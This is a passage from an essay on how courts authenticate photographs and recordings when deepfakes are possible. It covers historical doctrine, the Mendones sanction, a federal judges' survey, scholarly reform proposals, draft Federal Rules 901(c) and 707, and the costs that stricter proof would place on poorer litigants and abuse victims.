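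Courts came to treat photographs like drawings. New York's highest court held in 1881 that photographs "do not differ in kind of proof from the pictures of a painter". A witness had to confirm that the picture was a fair likeness, and the picture then only illustrated the witness's testimony. Lawyers call this pictorial testimony. In theory, a faked photograph was therefore no worse than a lying witness, whom the other side could cross-examine.

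Cheng calls the theory an embarrassment because it relied on a person to vouch for a photograph that, before deepfakes, was usually more reliable than the person. The theory also failed when nobody had seen the event. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), the bank's camera started only after the staff had been locked in the vault, so no teller could say whether the film was accurate. Government witnesses who had not seen the robbery explained how the film was loaded, what triggered the camera, who had handled the film and how it was developed. The appeals court accepted this as enough.

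Under the silent witness theory, a recording can prove what it shows if someone establishes that a reliable process produced it. The theory suits a camera that an institution controls, because its staff can account for the recording from the start. It works less well for a file that has passed through several phones. Diamantis and colleagues add that courts often don't explore whether someone altered a recording afterwards.

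### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

*Mendones*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, is one of the first known cases in which a party offered a deepfake as genuine evidence and the judge caught it. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted a video of a witness who also appeared in a genuine recording. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that in the deepfake the witness's voice was flat and disjointed, her face was blurry, and she twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds.

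In September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected but not proved the use of AI, and she refused in November. The dismissal ended the whole lawsuit, including any claims that had merit.

Kolakowski caught a poor fake by looking at it, and a better one might have passed. But the video showed a real, identifiable person, so a court could have asked her whether she had recorded it. That would have worked however good the fake was, as Kimberly Philbrick's denial did in the Graceland case. A court can't rely on this when nobody knows who made the recording and the people in it are dead or have an interest in the outcome.

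### How often courts see deepfakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 judges who replied (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this only once. The response rate was 45%, and judges who had dealt with a deepfake dispute may have been more likely to answer.

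The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned and any genuine recording that lawyers decided not to use. It also left out state courts, which handle nearly all divorce and custody cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

A federal judge, replying to the committee, pointed it to a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without a public explanation, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fabricated recording can lead to charges before any judge considers whether it is authentic.

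### One anonymous video

Scholars have proposed several ways for courts to deal with deepfakes, and a hard case shows how they differ. Suppose a security guard shoots a man dead in an empty car park and says the man was reaching for a weapon. A week later, an anonymous account sends the man's family a phone video that shows him with his hands raised. The sender doesn't answer messages, and the messaging service has stripped the file's metadata. The family sues the guard, whose lawyer calls the video a deepfake.

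Under the existing rules, the family could point to details that match other evidence, such as the man's clothes, a broken street light and the number of shots. The judge would probably find that a reasonable jury could conclude the video was authentic. If nothing connected the video to the car park, the judge could exclude it even under Rule 901's low threshold.

Cheng would leave those rules unchanged and expects jurors to rely on the witness who presents a recording, but this case has no such witness. Cheng accepts that if fakes become common, images might have no independent value as evidence, so the jury could see the video and give it almost no weight. That would be reasonable if most anonymous videos were fake, but unfair to the family if jurors had been alarmed by a few famous deepfakes.

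Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, want a stricter balancing test for electronic evidence that a judge has reason to suspect is fake. Judges can normally exclude relevant evidence as prejudicial only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Under the stricter test, the party offering the suspect evidence would have to show that its value outweighs the prejudice. Grimm told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that fake evidence is old but that so many people have never before been able to produce it "so convincingly". He and Grossman also worry that jurors can't put a vivid fake out of their minds, even after learning that it is fake.

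The test is hard to apply to the car park video because the judge doesn't know how likely it is to be fake. The video is the best evidence in the case if it is genuine and extremely prejudicial if it is fake, so the balance depends on that likelihood.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino proposes that judges decide whether a recording is authentic before the jury sees it, much as they screen expert testimony. The family would have to persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not genuine. This would keep many fakes away from jurors. But judges are no better than jurors at spotting fakes, so the family would probably need a forensic expert. As generators improve, an expert's finding no trace of AI will be weaker evidence that a recording is genuine.

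John LaMonaca proposed in 2020 that courts require corroboration, meaning other evidence that supports the recording. This seems the most useful addition because it gives the family something to look for. A shop's camera might show the man arriving in the same clothes, or a pathologist might find that the bullet's path fits raised arms. But a forger could make a video fit the news reports, so corroboration is strongest when it confirms something the forger couldn't have known. If the video shows a second bullet hitting a wall, and police find that bullet only after the video arrives, forgery is hard to believe.

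An early upload time can also help show that a video is real. If the family's lawyer gets platform records showing that someone uploaded the video eight minutes after the shooting, a forger would have had very little time to make it. Bologna's next-day deadline for registering contracts made backdating difficult for a similar reason. Upload times are becoming weaker evidence as AI tools get faster, and they don't help when a video first appears a week later.

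Diamantis and colleagues plan for fakes that nobody can ever detect. They argue against banning deepfakes, because lying in court is already a crime and nobody can enforce a ban on something undetectable. They also oppose excluding every recording that AI could have made. People correctly judge whether a statement is true only about 54% of the time, yet courts have always had to deal with lying witnesses, which they do by looking at context and through cross-examination.

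The main example is a woman who accidentally records a car crash while filming her dog doing a trick. She didn't notice the crash, but she testifies that she made the video and produces the phone with the original file. She has no connection to either driver and so no reason to fake a green light in the video.

That is a convincing answer for her video, but the family has no disinterested witness, no phone and no original file, and it has an obvious motive to want such a video to exist. Diamantis and colleagues would presumably still let the jury weigh the family's video. That seems better than excluding it, because the dead man can't testify and the jury could be left with only the guard's account.

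The disagreement is partly about whether jurors will learn to judge recordings sensibly. Cheng thinks they will, as do Diamantis and colleagues, while Grossman, Grimm and Delfino want judges to step in. Untrained viewers did so poorly in the photograph experiment by Tan and colleagues that neither judges nor jurors should decide mainly by looking. This is another reason to prefer corroboration.

### The federal rule held in reserve

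The advisory committee has considered deepfakes since 2023 and has drafted a rule, 901(c), without proposing it. Under the working draft, a party who says that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it did. If that party does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The first step is meant to stop lawyers from casting doubt on genuine evidence without any support. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a trial in which the court let the defence ask an agent whether AI had manipulated a video, although the defence lawyer had nothing to suggest it had. Other judges have been stricter. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing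 connected the demonstration to the case. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that the guidance for Canadian judges cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

With the car park video, however, the guard's lawyer may clear the first step too easily. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in the record of who has held it. All three would be true of a genuine video that reached the family through an anonymous account. A judge wouldn't have to treat them as enough, but the committee could say that they are normal for files sent through messaging services.

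The second step conflicts with Cheng's theory. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily show that an item is more likely than not authentic, because the witness may also have been fooled. This is a good reason to doubt someone who only recognises a voice, but a poor one to doubt the woman with the dog, who made the recording and still has the phone. The note would be better if it distinguished people who recorded or saw an event from people who only recognise someone in the recording.

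In May 2026 the committee decided against an amendment for now, citing the survey and the small number of known cases. It heard from experts in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish recent synthetic media from real recordings. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

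Even with a draft ready, changing a federal rule takes years. A change normally needs public comment and approval by several bodies, including the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. If the committee published Rule 901(c) for comment in August 2027, it would normally take effect in December 2029. Waiting is still defensible while cases are rare, but judges will have to handle any sudden increase under the existing rules.

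Proposed Rule 707 addresses a different problem, evidence that is known to come from AI, such as a facial recognition match. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025, and many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee rewrote the rule to refer to artificial intelligence, but in May 2026 it decided not to publish the new version yet. For the round of public comment that opened in August 2026, U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) listed only Rules 104 and 902 among the evidence rules.

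Rule 707 could also affect disputes about deepfakes, because an AI detector's result is itself AI output. Under the rewritten draft, the family in the car park case could not ordinarily show the jury a detector's result on the video without an expert to explain why the detector was reliable. That requirement is sensible, given how badly detectors have done on new generators, but it would add to the family's costs.

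### Making lawyers check

Some states require the people who submit evidence to check it. A Louisiana law in force since August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who should have known that an exhibit was fake can violate this law, whereas the usual professional rule only forbids offering evidence the lawyer knows is false.

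This resembles the rule in *Price v. Neal*, which put the loss on the person best able to check the signature. A lawyer can ask to see the client's phone, look for the original file and ask who else was there. These checks take little effort, and a client who is lying may give up when the lawyer asks for the phone. But lawyers might turn away clients whose evidence is hard to verify, and the duty doesn't cover people without a lawyer, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*.

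Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and people representing themselves in the state's courts must independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, or risk sanctions that end the case. The rule should catch careless use of AI, such as citing invented court decisions. Someone who fakes a video on purpose already knows it is false, so for them the rule mainly adds the threat of sanctions.

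### What stricter proof would cost

Any rule that keeps out fakes also keeps out some genuine recordings. As an example with invented figures, suppose that requiring corroboration blocks 90% of fake anonymous videos and 40% of genuine ones. The table compares this with a rule that excludes every anonymous video.

| Anonymous videos that are fake | Genuine videos lost per fake blocked, corroboration required | Genuine videos lost per fake blocked, all excluded |
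|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 44 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 444 | 999 |

If fakes are as rare in court as the judges' survey suggests, strict rules would exclude a lot of good evidence to stop a few forgeries. But anonymous videos are probably fake more often than other exhibits, and the harm from each kind of mistake depends on the case. Admitting a fake that sends an innocent person to prison is worse than excluding a genuine video from a small contract dispute. Courts could reasonably demand more proof that a recording is genuine from prosecutors, who can get search warrants and use police laboratories, than from a tenant suing over a leaking roof.

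Poorer litigants would find strict rules hardest to meet. Diamantis and colleagues quote the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn's prediction that getting a video admitted may require "additional motion practice, witness testimony, and forensic tools". If an expert costs $5,000 and the dispute is worth $4,000, a party with a genuine video would lose money by defending it. A richer opponent could force a low settlement by threatening to challenge the video. The draft rule's first step limits this tactic, as long as judges don't accept missing metadata as enough to satisfy it.

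Victims of abuse often have little evidence except a recording. A victim whose abuser checks or destroys their phone might save a threatening voicemail by playing it aloud and recording it on a friend's phone. The original file would be missing, the copy would have no useful metadata, and the only witness would be the victim, whom the abuser's lawyer would call biased. Abuse at home rarely has an independent witness, so victims could seldom meet a court's requirement for one. A phone company's call log would be easier to get. It couldn't show what the caller said, but it could confirm that a call came from the abuser's number at the right time.

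Moving trust from recordings to witnesses also favours people whom jurors already believe. Cheng notes that police forces widely adopted body cameras because people distrusted officers' testimony, and worries that disfavoured groups will find it harder to be believed in court. This is a serious drawback of Cheng's own approach. A bystander's video matters most when it contradicts someone jurors would believe over the victim, so if jurors stop trusting such videos, they will accept the official account more often.

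Police would also find it easier than bystanders to prove that their recordings are genuine, because a department can keep body-camera footage in a controlled system and have a technician certify it. A bystander has only a phone and perhaps a copy on social media. A C2PA signature could narrow the gap, although some fakes have carried valid ones. Pfefferkorn, in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, relays a warning from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, that the need to disprove false recordings creates incentives for more surveillance. Someone who fears a fabricated video might record their own whereabouts all day and give up a lot of privacy to guard against something that will probably never happen.
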